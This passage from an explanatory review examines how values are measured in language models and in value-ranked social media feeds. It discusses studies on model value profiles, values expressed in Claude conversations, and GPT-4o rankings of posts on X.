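The design of the questions could also explain this result. In one request, a mother is upset that her former partner plans to take their three-year-old to his new girlfriend's house. The options include insisting on being consulted about all future plans, reminding him of family traditions, and proposing a meeting to clarify what the two of them had agreed. Someone who cares deeply about tradition could still suggest the meeting because it deals with the problem. If the action written for one value is usually the most sensible, models and people will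 choose it whatever their priorities. Asking people to rate how helpful each option is, and then comparing choices between equally helpful options, would separate the influence of values from that of helpfulness.

Chance also exaggerates how much more people vary than models do. If a person chooses a value 10 per cent of the time over 107 questions, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points, so two people with identical priorities could have noticeably different profiles. The models' averages come from thousands of questions and five prompts, which removes nearly all of this noise. When people saw a question again with its options reordered, they gave the same answer only 69 per cent of the time.

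Chetvergov and colleagues compared several kinds of evidence on the same situations. Each model rated possible responses one at a time, chose between pairs of them shown in both orders, and wrote its own answer. In the typical configuration with usable data, the model chose the response it had rated higher about 73 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The table shows how similar the ranking of the ten values was across the kinds of evidence.

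| Evidence from the same model | Median rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Ratings and choices | .73 |
| Choices and free answers | .50 |
| Ratings and free answers | .43 |
| Portrait questionnaire and free answers | .04 |

The last row is based on 14 configurations and the others on 17. Across all configurations, conformity and benevolence ranked highest in the ratings, self-direction and conformity in the choices, and benevolence and security in the free answers. Averaging the three profiles would hide these differences.

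The near-zero result for the questionnaire is well below the profile correlations that Ponizovskiy and colleagues found for people's essays and Facebook posts. But the people chose their own topics, at least on Facebook, while the models responded to situations they were given. Someone asked about a burglary will write about security no matter how much she values it. A fairer test would compare models on the same situations and check whether those with higher security ratings also write about security more.

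In all 17 configurations that met the study's standards, the model also tended to strongly prefer its own earlier answer to the prepared alternatives, even where the values inferred from that answer differed from those in its ratings. It may have recognised its own style or judged the answer to be better. Whatever the reason, a ten-value profile leaves out much of what determines these choices.

People's values don't fully predict their behaviour either, so a model meant to resemble people should link the two neither more weakly nor more strongly than people do. *Teaching Values to Machines* (2026) applies this standard. It gave simulated populations the 40-portrait questionnaire and five tests of behaviour and personality, including a game in which players trade their own money against donations to charity, and compared the results with human responses.

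### Values in real conversations

Questionnaires and prepared scenarios leave out most of what people ask chatbots about. Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025), in *Values in the Wild*, examined real use of Claude, the chatbot made by their employer, Anthropic. They started with 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which the answers depended on judgement more than on facts. Most of the answers came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was also the model used to identify the values in them.

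The researchers let the model name values freely instead of starting from Schwartz's list. They defined a value as any normative consideration that seemed to guide a response. This produced 3,307 different values, which they grouped into practical, epistemic (concerning knowledge and reasoning), social, protective and personal values. The most common individual values were helpfulness (23.4 per cent of conversations), professionalism (22.9 per cent), transparency (17.4 per cent) and clarity (16.6 per cent).

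The researchers found a counterpart in their taxonomy for each of Schwartz's values. Stimulation, for example, corresponds to groups such as "intellectual curiosity and exploration" and "playfulness and humor". However, practical and epistemic values made up more than half of all mentions, and these have few close counterparts in his theory. Clarity and thoroughness, for instance, are qualities of good work more than goals in life. A Schwartz classifier would have to ignore such values or force them into categories such as achievement, unless it had additional categories like the one for objectivity in the Touché dataset.

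The study also extracted values from users' messages. The researchers counted values that Claude stated or implied but, to protect privacy, only those that users stated explicitly. Under these rules, Claude expressed at least one value in 98.6 per cent of conversations and users in 45.1 per cent. Authenticity was the most common user value, at 3.8 per cent, and appeared in 6.0 per cent of Claude's responses, but these figures cannot be compared directly because the counting rules differed. Even with identical rules, people answering the same requests would be a better human reference than users, who are asking for help rather than giving it.

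Some of the values counted as Claude's also came from users' requests. If someone asks for help making a speech sound authentic and Claude helps, authenticity counts as one of Claude's values. A different set of users would therefore have produced a different profile from the same model. Conversations in which Claude strongly resisted a request reveal more about its own values, because there they differ from the user's. These conversations made up 3 per cent of the sample and typically involved requests likely to break Anthropic's rules. Claude responded to those requests by expressing values such as preventing harm.

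Human reviewers judged that the extracted values accurately represented the conversation 98.8 per cent of the time. This is good evidence that the labels were reasonable but weaker evidence that they were complete, since reviewers who check whether the listed values are present may not notice what is missing. When a model labels its own writing, the labels might also omit assumptions that shaped both the writing and the labelling.

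### Feeds ranked by Schwartz's values

A social media feed expresses values through the posts it selects. Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, tested whether people could recognise a feed ranked by a value they held. GPT-4o rated each post from 0 to 6 on the nineteen refined values, giving 0 if the post was unrelated or opposed to the value. A post's score was the sum of its ratings, each multiplied by a weight between −1 and 1:

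score = w₁ × rating₁ + w₂ × rating₂ + … + w₁₉ × rating₁₉

Suppose someone gives caring a weight of 1 and dominance a weight of −1. A post rated 5 for caring and 2 for dominance scores 3, so it appears above a post rated 2 for caring and 0 for dominance, which scores 2.

In the first experiment, 141 American users of X completed the 57-item questionnaire. The researchers then drew about 270 posts at a time from each person's "For You" feed, which X ranks mainly by predicted engagement, such as likes and replies. They showed the person two unlabelled feeds of twenty posts, one in X's order and one ranked by a single value that the person had rated highly. Participants identified the value-ranked feed in 76 per cent of trials, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

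Participants most easily recognised values such as caring (90 per cent of trials) and concern for all people (89 per cent). They found self-direction in action harder to recognise (62 per cent). They did no better than guessing on interpersonal conformity (47 per cent), though only 17 trials tested it. The experiment is good evidence that GPT-4o can find posts that clearly express many of the values. It does not test how well GPT-4o rates ordinary posts, because participants saw only the twenty highest-scoring posts out of hundreds.

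In the second experiment, 250 people set the weights with sliders. They recognised their own feed 73 per cent of the time if they had changed one slider and 62 per cent if they had changed more. Among the 47 who could use all nineteen sliders, the settings correlated with their questionnaire profiles at .39 on average. What people want to see therefore only partly matches what they value; someone who values achievement, for example, may not want to read more about other people's promotions.

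Jahanbakhsh and colleagues also report that X's feed favours individualistic values, with hedonism and stimulation the strongest of the nineteen. They measured a value's strength by adding up its ratings, with less weight for posts further down:

strength = sum of rating ÷ log₂(position + 1)

The weights for twenty posts add up to about 7.04, so dividing a strength by that number converts it back into an average rating. Hedonism's strength of 8.86 becomes 1.26 on the scale from 0 to 6, and stimulation's 7.13 becomes 1.01. Values with a personal focus average .59, compared with .22 for those with a social focus, but even the strongest value is faint in a typical post.

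Differences this small require accurate ratings. The researchers checked GPT-4o against posts that Epstein and colleagues had collected. Its ratings were .95 points from the average reader's, compared with 1.07 for an individual reader, but a program that rated everything 0 would come even closer on those posts. GPT-4o also did worse than an individual reader on stimulation, hedonism and achievement. If GPT-4o tends to overrate these three values, some of the feed's apparent individualism comes from its errors.

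The human ratings give some reason to suspect this. Epstein's readers saw more caring than hedonism, but their sample overrepresented rarer values, so the comparison is inconclusive. People could settle the question by rating a random sample of posts from the experiment's feeds.

Even if the ratings are accurate, the emphasis on pleasure and novelty may not be caused by ranking by engagement, because people may just post a lot of jokes and holiday pictures. To isolate the effect of ranking, researchers would have to compare the "For You" feed with the posts X could have shown but didn't, or at least with posts from the accounts a user follows. Epstein and colleagues collected both kinds of feed, partly to allow such comparisons.

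Schwartz's list may also be too narrow for what people want from a feed. In *Alexandria*, Kolluri, Su and colleagues (2025) built a browser extension that re-ranks posts on X by 78 values taken from six other sources, including Weld and colleagues' survey of Reddit communities. Ten of the twelve people they interviewed preferred the full set to a single value system.

In a larger experiment with 257 people, the 44 who had the full library tended to promote posts that were cheerful, useful or of high quality, and to demote spam and posts expressing restraint. Cheerfulness is fairly close to hedonism, but usefulness, quality and freedom from spam have no clear place on Schwartz's circle. Users could not directly ask for these in a feed ranked only by Schwartz's values.
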